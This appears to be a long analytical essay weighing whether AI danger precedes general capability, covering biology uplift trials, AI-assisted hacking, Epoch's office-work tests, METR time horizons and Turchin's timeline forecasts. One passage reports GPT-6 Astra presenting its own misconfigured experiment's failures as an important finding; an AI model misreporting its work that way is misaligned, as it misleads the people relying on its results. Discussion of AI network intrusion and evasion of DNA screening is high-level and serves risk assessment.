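General chatbots can answer many specialist questions in biology. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. But answering questions is different from helping a person carry out a task, and two trials published in 2026 measured that help directly.

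In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to chatbots were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which expert scores existed. The chatbots often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were probably not getting the most out of them.

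*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the other trial, in which 153 novices attempted a series of standard tasks in a laboratory, with chatbots or with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the chatbot group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the central tasks, and the difference was not significant. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that a chatbot multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range extended from 0.74, which would be a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

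The two findings are consistent if hands-on skill was the bottleneck. A chatbot can supply the knowledge and the plan, but the novice still has to do the lab work. Morris, Altman and colleagues made the same point about weakest abilities, but here the weakest ability is the human user's. Both trials used models well behind those of late 2026, so neither is good evidence that the help from chatbots is still so limited.

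Companies have taken precautions before they had proof that their models were dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, designed for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make or obtain a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but could no longer rule it out. In its own trial, people who used Opus 4 to write a plan scored about two and a half times as high as people who used only the internet. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help novices. These dates mark when the companies became worried, and neither company claimed that they mark when AI became dangerous, although they are often cited that way.

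Biological design tools learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and they can't hold a conversation, write a program or plan a journey. They are the closest real systems to the narrow but dangerous one that Turchin imagined. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. The experiment showed that a narrow model can write a whole viral genome that works, although these viruses do not infect people and the developers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the models' original training data.

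Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for sequences linked to dangerous proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that this software often missed AI-redesigned versions of such proteins. The researchers worked with the software's makers on an update, and the updated software caught, on average, 97% of the versions most likely to still function. The tests were done entirely on computers, and the researchers made none of the proteins. Turchin's second premise depends on the race between attack and defence, and in this small example the defenders responded before anyone was known to have used the method.

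A design tool performs only one step of a long process, and its user needs expertise to use the result. These tools therefore mainly extend what experts can do, while chatbots mainly help people who know less. A general model that could operate a design tool and explain its output might help less expert people use it, and the danger would then come from the two systems together, as Baum suggested.

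### Failing at office work

GPT-6.2 Astra was failing at the routine work of a small research organisation in the same autumn that it was breaking into Zero Energy. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The staff graded the output by the standards they apply to each other.

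The first results came in October. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) says that the test used six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. No piece of work reached 100%, and a manager would have rejected each one or sent it back for revision.

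In general the models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, produced a chart too cluttered to read.

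Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra again scored 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor at breaking into a network but no better at Epoch's work. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

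This failure supports only limited conclusions, because the tasks come from a single organisation and work that meets nine requirements out of ten still fails. A test will also always show models failing if it drops tasks once models master them, and Hong and colleagues had removed one simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

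A likely explanation for the contrast with Zero Energy is the difference in feedback. A hacker finds out at once whether a login works, and can keep trying for hours at a few dollars a time. Someone who plans a research project or designs a chart gets no such signal and has to know what good work looks like. This would explain why the same model could do original research inside a computer network but take its own mistake for a finding when it ran an experiment.

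### Does the uneven profile support Turchin?

At first sight, these results match Turchin's prediction. The AI system can't do a junior researcher's job, but it can attack a well-defended network for the price of a cheap flight. Anyone who waited to worry until AI could do all human work would have missed this danger.

GPT-6.2 Astra, however, is not a narrow system. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the models behind the cyber results of spring 2026 were general-purpose. GPT-6 Astra is broader still. OpenAI describes it filling in forms, organising a calendar, analysing scientific data and building websites, and it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. No specialised hacking program appears as a competitor in any of these results.

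Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, support the same conclusion. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, the highest at that time. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy on every attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and the institute has not yet run other companies' models on this range. But the comparison suggests that hacking skill rises steeply with general ability, so a small gain in general ability can bring a large gain in hacking skill.

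Skill at hacking may come with general ability because breaking into an unfamiliar network requires reading documentation, writing software, forming theories about how a system works and keeping track of a plan for many hours. A model that can do all this must also be good at many other things. A chess program can be superhuman yet narrow because chess requires none of these skills.

For cyber security, then, the second reading, that the danger came with generality, is the better one. Only a weaker version of Turchin's claim still holds, that a system can become dangerous before it is *fully* general, and even this depends on the definition of AGI. GPT-6.2 Astra falls short of Epoch's standard of replacing a member of staff, so by that definition the danger came first. But a model of this kind might already meet the "Competent" standard in DeepMind's grid, in which case the danger and AGI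 arrived at about the same time. Turchin defines danger by its effects, which settles whether a system is dangerous but not whether the danger came before AGI.

The strong version of his argument is still more likely to hold in biology. A biological design tool is narrow by any definition, and it already does something that no unaided human could. But nobody has shown that such a tool by itself makes a catastrophe much easier to cause.

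### From capability to harm

If AI had made attacks much easier, there should be some sign of it outside the laboratory. The clearest change so far is that people are finding more software flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. The rise partly reflects defenders' work, since it followed Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws so that software owners can fix them.

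Attackers exploit only a small share of the security flaws that become public. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck found the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. But if the total has doubled and the share has not changed, attackers are exploiting about 1,400 flaws instead of 700. The number of 2026 flaws exploited may still rise, because attackers sometimes take months to use a flaw.

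Counts of attacks conflict. One public database, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists 80 reported attacks in 2025 in which the attackers used AI or probably did, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The nature of the attacks changed more than their number, with AI doing part of the attack itself in 13 of the 80 cases in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026. AI ran only 25 of all 289 attacks since 2023 on its own. The database counts published reports, and journalists and security firms now look harder for AI, so closer scrutiny probably explains some of the increase.

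Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran in June and September 2026, and finds no detectable rise in the share of US adults affected by cyber incidents. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) repeats a claim from a social media post that the annual rate of incidents had risen from 3,500 to almost 10,000. The post does not explain what counts as an incident, so the claim deserves little weight. The polls are sounder, but they cover only three months, ended before GPT-6.2 Astra existed, and would miss attacks on companies that their customers never heard about.

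The gap between capability and harm most likely exists because few people who want to cause harm can use the best models without safeguards. That may change as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, improve. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model performs about as well on cyber security tests as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skill will be free to download by about the middle of 2027, and no company will be able to vet its users or restore safeguards they remove.

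## Dates from trends in hardware, performance and history

The estimate that by mid-2027 a freely downloadable model will match the hacking skill of late 2026's leading models assumes that a lag measured in the past will continue. Turchin's "before 2030" depends on several assumptions of the same kind. He extrapolated a series of growth trends to levels he associated with human ability and found that most would reach them around 2025. He made these projections in 2018 and 2021, so most can now be compared with what happened. Current forecasts rely heavily on newer measures of AI progress, which have largely replaced these projections.

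### Hardware

Turchin used hardware as a stand-in for ability for several reasons. Neural networks, the technology behind current AI, began to advance rapidly once graphics chips made computing cheap. Among animals, performance correlates with the size of the cortex. And even if researchers ran out of ideas, enough computing power would eventually let them simulate a scanned brain. He therefore asked when computers would match the brain, and set his danger threshold at 10^16 operations a second.

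The line is less cautious than he intended. He wanted a figure from the lowest tenth of the estimates of the brain's power, but 10^16 is the bottom of the range that Katja Grace gave for the *median* estimate. The lowest estimate she found was 3 × 10^13, and a $400,000 computer that Nvidia released in March 2018 was already more than 60 times as fast. The highest was 10^25, about 38 doublings above the lowest. Those doublings would take 77 years if computing power doubled every two years. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months, and at that pace they would take 11 years. So no one can get a date from even a perfectly measured hardware trend without first settling how much hardware is enough.

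Turchin noted that supercomputers had already passed his threshold. Summit, a US machine from 2018, performed 2 × 10^17 operations a second, or 3 × 10^18 of the simpler operations that neural networks use, which are 20 and 300 times the threshold respectively. No Dangerous AI appeared in the three years between his two versions. He concluded that large companies had enough hardware for human-level AI and that algorithms were now the main limit. That is a fair conclusion, but it means that hardware can no longer be used to predict when Dangerous AI will arrive. Sufficient hardware was at best a necessary condition, and having already met it is consistent with danger next year or next century.

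Operations per second are also the wrong measure, because they indicate how fast a machine could run a mind, and most of the difficulty is in producing one. Turchin partly concedes this when he writes that even a correct model of a human mind would need extensive education.

### Networks, data and training

A neural network stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. Turchin treats these as rough equivalents of synapses, the connections between brain cells. An adult brain has 100 to 500 trillion synapses. GPT-1 had 110 million parameters in June 2018, GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020, and Megatron-Turing had 530 billion in October 2021. Turchin calculated that language models would reach 100 trillion parameters by 2024 if they grew tenfold a year.

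Leading models of 2024 came nowhere near the projected 100 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models of December 2024 with a published size, had 671 billion, less than a hundredth of that number. OpenAI and some other companies had stopped publishing sizes, but nobody has credibly reported a leading model of that year with anything like 100 trillion. Turchin's own figures already showed growth slowing. Size grew only threefold in the 17 months from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing, and at that pace models would reach 100 trillion parameters in mid-2028. Extending his figures for image-recognition networks gives a date in the mid-2030s.

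The projection failed partly because model size is a poor measure of capability. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the largest models were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on, and that a smaller model trained on more text performed better with the same amount of computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts this correction among the easy gains that AI research has already used up. The failed projection is therefore no reason to worry less, since models far smaller than Turchin expected went on to do much of what he feared.

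His projection for data was much more accurate. He estimated a child's visual experience up to the age of 12 at about 100,000 hours of video, or about 10 billion images at 30 frames a second. The largest image collection that researchers had used for training contained about 375 million. If that number doubled every eight months, it would reach 10 billion within five doublings, in 2021 or 2022. Google researchers described a training collection of that size in 2022, as he had projected.

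But the milestone didn't bring what Turchin had hoped to use it to predict. Three years later, GPT-5 still scored only four out of ten for visual processing on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Turchin had also extrapolated from a 2017 result to suggest that performance would be nearly perfect at 100 billion images. When Google DeepMind researchers trained models on that many in 2025, performance on many common tests had levelled off, although it still improved on images from less well-represented cultures.

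Test scores were similarly misleading. On ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, the error rate fell from 27% in 2011 to the human level of 5% in 2015 and then to 1.5% in 2017. Turchin inferred from this and similar trends that AI might come close to human performance in other important areas as early as 2023. But labelling photographs is a small part of what people do with their eyes, and a system could beat people at it while remaining bad at other visual tasks.

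Turchin also cites a calculation by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who estimated that human-level performance would take 2.2 million times as much computing as GPT-3. That is just over 21 doublings, which Gwern rounded up to 22. At 3.4 months per doubling, they would take about six and a quarter years. Gwern gave a date of 2027, which fits a start at the beginning of 2021, though counting from GPT-3's release in May 2020 gives August 2026. Gwern thought 2027 seemed a little unlikely. Turchin agreed, because so much computing would have cost over a trillion dollars at the prices of the time, and he thought it achievable only in the 2030s. However, his abstract extrapolates to roughly human-level performance around 2025.

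The doubts were justified. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. It estimated that GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much computing as GPT-3, whereas Gwern's pace implied about 1,000 times as much. At Epoch's rate, the 2.2-million-fold increase arrives between mid-2029 and the end of 2030. That is three or four years later than at Gwern's pace, because a seemingly small error in the doubling time accumulates over 21 doublings.

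Yet by late 2026 AI was proving theorems that specialists could not, with far less computing than Gwern had thought necessary for human-level performance. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error and works best where a computer can check the answer. None of Turchin's quantities would have shown this progress, because they measure an AI system's inputs, and it makes more sense to measure its outputs.

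### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Until late 2026, METR used 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, each marked by a program. It paid skilled professionals to attempt them, typically about four to a task, and averaged the successful times to get the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical critique, reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, so METR relied on an expert's estimate instead.

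An AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the AI's chance of success, α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log2(t) = α/β.

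The choice of 50% reliability greatly affects the horizon. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), horizons at 80% reliability were roughly five times shorter than at 50%. That ratio implies that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. If the same curve held up to 99% reliability, the horizon there would be about 200 times shorter than at 50%, so a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to three or four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

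METR measures an AI's time horizon by how long tasks take people, though people often mistake it for how long the AI can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI that completes a two-hour task usually does so several times faster than a person. The people METR times are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knows the project might need much less than two hours. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

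The trend has made the measure famous. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks in January, gives these doubling times:

| Models released | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The trend changed when METR changed the tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR considers the new set better overall, but the difference suggests that the doubling time is not accurate to the nearest week.

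In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviews her forecast of AI time horizons. In January the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours to allow for a possible acceleration, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she already thought her forecast much too conservative. In November *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, this matches Cotra's 80th percentile, though METR had changed its tasks again. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, had predicted a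 slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but no slowdown had appeared by November.

### Where the horizon stops being informative

The first problem is a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models succeeded at almost everything in it. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and from May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks.

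Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects METR's time horizons more than it affects their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. Plausible systematic errors moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because making every horizon 2.3 times too long doesn't change the time between doublings. The analysis couldn't rule out an error that grows with task length, which would happen if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people.

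Nguyen and Fithian raise a deeper objection, that equal multiples of task length are not equal gains in ability. They estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes a person. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

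This weakens the part of the trend from GPT-4, which had a horizon of under four minutes, to the models of 2024, but it doesn't account for the recent speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, already above the flat stretch. Nine months later, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, which means the horizon doubled about every 113 days.

The tasks are also less messy than most work. METR's first paper found much lower performance on "messier" tasks, and the November update included some tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with Epoch's experience of giving its office work to AI.

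Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated to recent models were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the benchmark and workplace figures come from different tasks. If real work improved at the same pace as the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of only 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period, but if the difference in growth lasts, the gap will keep widening and the benchmark trend will be little help in predicting when AI can do real research.

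Finally, the trend has no defined endpoint. Suppose the critical threshold is a task that takes a person a working year, about 2,000 hours. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach it in mid-2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in autumn 2029 at the older pace of one doubling every 196 days. But nobody has established that a working year is the right threshold, and one ten times higher would add a year even at the faster pace. Turchin set definite thresholds for quantities that turned out not to matter much, while METR measures a better quantity but has no threshold. Tadepalli avoids this problem by using the horizon's growth, rather than its level, as an input to a model of AI research.

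### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines its tests using item-response theory, a family of methods that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together, and a model's expected score depends on the difference between the two. If model A beats model B on an easy test, and model C beats A on a hard test that B never took, the index can still place C above B. As models master the old tests, new ones can be added, so the index can track progress for longer than any single test.

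A point, however, has no meaning outside the index. As Nguyen and Fithian observe, METR ties ability to the time humans take on tasks and Epoch does not, which lets Epoch use many more tests but makes the result harder to interpret. For instance, the four-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave no indication of how differently they did on Zero Energy.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI ability has this defect. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer, but no one has shown that a point on any AI scale is the same amount of ability. Lewis accepts that benchmarks usually put models in the right order, but argues that they can't establish how much better one model is than another, or whether progress is accelerating. This complicates a prominent finding from November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential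 RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had gained on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure is sound as a measure of points gained, but it measures growth in ability only if points at the top of the scale represent the same amount of ability as points lower down.

Lewis's objection is correct but perhaps too sweeping. A scale with uneven units can still be useful if reaching a certain score reliably precedes something people care about. The index would lose even this use if models reached the top of all its tests, or if the tests didn't cover the abilities that matter most, such as judgement in research.

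### Growth that reaches infinity

Turchin's longest trends come from history. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

Exponential growth never does this. It is proportional to the size of the population, so the population takes the same time to double however large it gets. Turchin cites an explanation by Andrey Korotayev of why growth might be faster. For most of history, technology limited how many people the world could feed, and more people had more ideas. If technology advances in proportion both to the number of people and to the technology they already have, and population keeps pace with technology, then population grows in proportion to its own square:

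dP/dt = kP²

Dividing by P² and integrating gives −1/P = kt + c, where c is a constant. This rearranges to

P = 1 / (k(T − t))

where T is a fixed date that depends on k and the starting population. As t approaches T, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and P grows without limit. Another way to see it is that whenever the population doubles, the time left until T halves. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25 and 12.5, and infinitely many of them fit into 200 years.

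A simplified version of the curve, set to match the 3 billion people alive in 1960, gives 7.5 billion for 2000 and 29 billion for 2020. The actual populations were about 6.1 and 7.8 billion. When the date came, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

Turchin writes that the law stopped working as early as the 1960s because people cannot reproduce as fast as it required. This can't be the whole reason, because the curve required growth of only about 1.7% a year in the late 1960s, and some countries have sustained 3%. Growth slowed because people with better incomes, schooling and contraception chose to have fewer children. This broke the equation's assumption that better technology leads to more people, long before any physical limit applied.

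Turchin tries to save the law by adding computers to the population, because their number is still growing quickly. But devices such as telephones don't have ideas, and a prediction can't be refuted if one changes what it counts after it fails. Adding computers would be more convincing if they ran AI systems that did research, but that possibility needs its own theory. Korotayev drew a different conclusion from the convergence of such curves around 2027 to 2029. He expected the old trends to end then and a global slowdown to begin.

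Alexander Panov's version uses the dates of revolutions in technology and society, with each interval 2.67 times shorter than the last. His original fit put the end of the series at 2004, give or take 15 years. Turchin restarted it from Panov's last two dates, 1830 and 1950, which are 120 years apart. The next intervals are then 45, 17 and 6 years. All the remaining intervals add up to 120 / (2.67 − 1), or 72 years, so the series ends near the end of 2021.

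By then Turchin could see that this was about to fail. He substituted 1991, when the Cold War ended and the internet era began, and 2012, when the neural network revolution began. The interval is now 21 years and the rest of the series adds up to 12.6, so the end comes at 2024.6, or August 2024. The new series puts revolutions near the end of 2019 and in late 2022, which could be matched to the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT. But the others it requires, one in late 2023, one in the spring of 2024 and infinitely many more by August, didn't happen.

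The result depends almost entirely on which two events are chosen. Using 1991 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives an end date around 2040, while using 2012 and 2022 gives 2028. Turchin's claim that historical projections "converge around 2030" has the same weakness. He got 2030 by averaging three revised dates, 2024, 2030 and 2036, and the middle one is the latest year in a range that Vernor Vinge gave in 1993 as a judgement about when superhuman AI would arrive.

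### Reasoning from one's place in time

Turchin's last method, which he calls "even more speculative", doesn't use a trend. It relies on an argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott that if you observe a process at a random moment, there is an even chance that it is in its second half, in which case the time remaining is no more than the time elapsed. Turchin dates AI research from 1951, so it was 67 years old in 2018. This gives even odds that it will have produced human-level AI by 2085.

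More generally, the chance that the process ends within x times its present age is x/(1 + x). Because the formula uses only the elapsed time, its 95% confidence interval is wide. The remaining time is between 1/39 of the elapsed time and 39 times the elapsed time, which puts the arrival of AI between late 2019 and the year 4631.

Turchin thought 2085 too late because the number of AI researchers had recently grown tenfold. He reasoned that the chance of finding the crucial idea had grown as much, and divided the 67 years by ten to get about 2025. But he still counted the earlier decades at full weight, although few people were working on AI then. If one instead counts years of work by researchers, and their number grows tenfold a decade, as Turchin assumes elsewhere, the total doubles about every three years. The even-odds date would then have been 2021 when calculated in 2018 and 2024 when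 calculated in 2021, and it would remain three years away whenever the calculation was repeated.

He didn't need the adjustment, because he was looking in his article for the earliest plausible date, with a probability of 10%, and Gott's unadjusted formula gives a 10% chance by the middle of 2025.

If everyone who ever watches a process applies Gott's rule, then by simple counting half of them will be right. That doesn't mean a particular observer should use it, because most people know something about where they are in the process. A doctor who meets a 90-year-old patient, for example, does not expect even odds of another 90 years. Turchin wrote about AI research in 2018 because progress had become exciting, so he was not a random observer of it either. The predicted date also depends on what is treated as random. Choosing at random among years gives 2085, while choosing among people who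 know this style of argument, whose number he thinks doubles every five to ten years, gives a date in the 2020s, and the method gives no basis for choosing between the two dates.

### Do the methods agree independently?

Turchin also draws an analogy with the race to build nuclear weapons. He compares the deep learning breakthrough of 2012 with the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, and 2017, when governments began to treat AI as a strategic prize, with 1939. The first atomic bomb came six years after 1939, so he expected military-grade AI in the early 2020s. A single case can't establish a general rule about arms races. AI was also already progressing more slowly than the analogy implied, since a step that took one year with fission had taken five with AI.

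Turchin says that his sources are only "partly independent", and mentions that surveys of experts reflect the technological trends that the experts have seen. The overlap goes further, because several of his methods largely track the same boom in neural networks. After 2012, money and people rushed into the field, which increased the computing used in training, the size of networks and the number of researchers. The year 2012 is also the starting point of the nuclear analogy and one of the two dates that set the end of the revised Panov series.

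Whether the methods are independent makes a large difference. If five independent methods each had a one-in-five chance of pointing to the 2020s by luck, the chance of all five doing so would be about 1 in 3,000. If a single cause drives all five, the chance is one in five.

Turchin also made choices that brought the dates together:

| Method | Another date from the same method | Date Turchin took | What made the difference |
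|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Mid-2030s | 2024 | Language models instead of image networks |
| Panov's series | 2004 | 2024.6 | A new pair of revolutions |
| Gott's formula | 2085 | 2025 | A tenfold correction for more researchers |

Each choice has an argument behind it and may well have been made in good faith. Someone who already finds 2025 plausible will tend to stop correcting a method once it gives that date. But the starting dates were 81 years apart, so the agreement between the final dates comes more from the corrections than from the evidence.

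The modern measures are better, but they aren't independent of each other either. METR and Epoch test many of the same models, mostly on problems a computer can mark, and forecasters sometimes convert one measure into the other, as in the horizons Naam criticises. If training on checkable problems raises scores faster than general ability, both measures will overstate progress. Records of real work are a more independent check, and those Naam collected suggest slower progress.

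## What takeoff speed means

Turchin's projections and METR's time horizons are ways to estimate timelines, meaning when AI will reach some level of ability. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, which neither method shows. If human-level AI arrives in 2060 and superintelligence follows three months later, the takeoff starts late but is fast. If human-level AI instead arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2048, the takeoff starts early and is slow, yet superintelligence still comes twelve years sooner.

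A commenter on the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* describes how transformative AI could arrive late and superintelligence could follow soon after. Suppose companies can reach superintelligence just by training larger models, but need 10^34 operations to do it, and the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10^33. Both systems arrive late because both amounts are enormous, but superintelligence needs only 3.3 times as much computing as the earlier system. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, superintelligence arrives nine or ten months after the earlier system.

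Timelines and takeoff speed may still be linked. Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect a longer wait before it starts. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues instead that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely, because only a handful of companies now lead the field and they could agree to go slowly. The two claims are compatible, since Cotra's is about what people who think AI progress is difficult will believe, and the other is about what companies could do if AI came soon.

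### The rival definitions

Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the calendar time between human-level AI and superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). It is less clear when this interval starts and ends. For example, Bostrom used "superintelligence" both for an AI that greatly exceeds individual people and for one that vastly exceeds all of humanity combined. An AI might pass individuals in a week and humanity years later, especially if people were using AI to become more capable in the meantime.

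Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, avoided both terms in a 2018 essay by defining takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year one. If output never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff in this sense. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this definition in a published conversation. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

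AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this standard, even the Industrial Revolution was slow. Estimates of prehistoric output are little better than guesses, but a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years.

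Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", which he also calls "FOOM", is local and sudden. A single AI starts to improve itself and soon leaves the rest of the world far behind. This can happen more slowly than his critics often assume. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that a takeoff lasting two years would still support his argument. He reasoned that a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and 10^19 in a century, so every pace that people consider reasonable fits into a narrow band of machine speeds. The economist Robin Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the takeoff would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years is hardly unheard of.

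Hanson also expects very fast growth, but he expects the whole economy to share in it and doubts that one AI will overtake the world. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast of a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Another transition, to still faster growth, could follow within a year or two.

Recent forecasts tend to measure takeoff speed as the time between two milestones. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, uses the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that the later system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. The interval would last four years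 if effective compute grew tenfold a year, or two years if AI's own help raised that growth to a hundredfold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from its Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Cotra prefers to measure progress outside the AI companies, by how many years of advances in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, at the old human pace, would fit into each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work in them.

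### One history under five definitions

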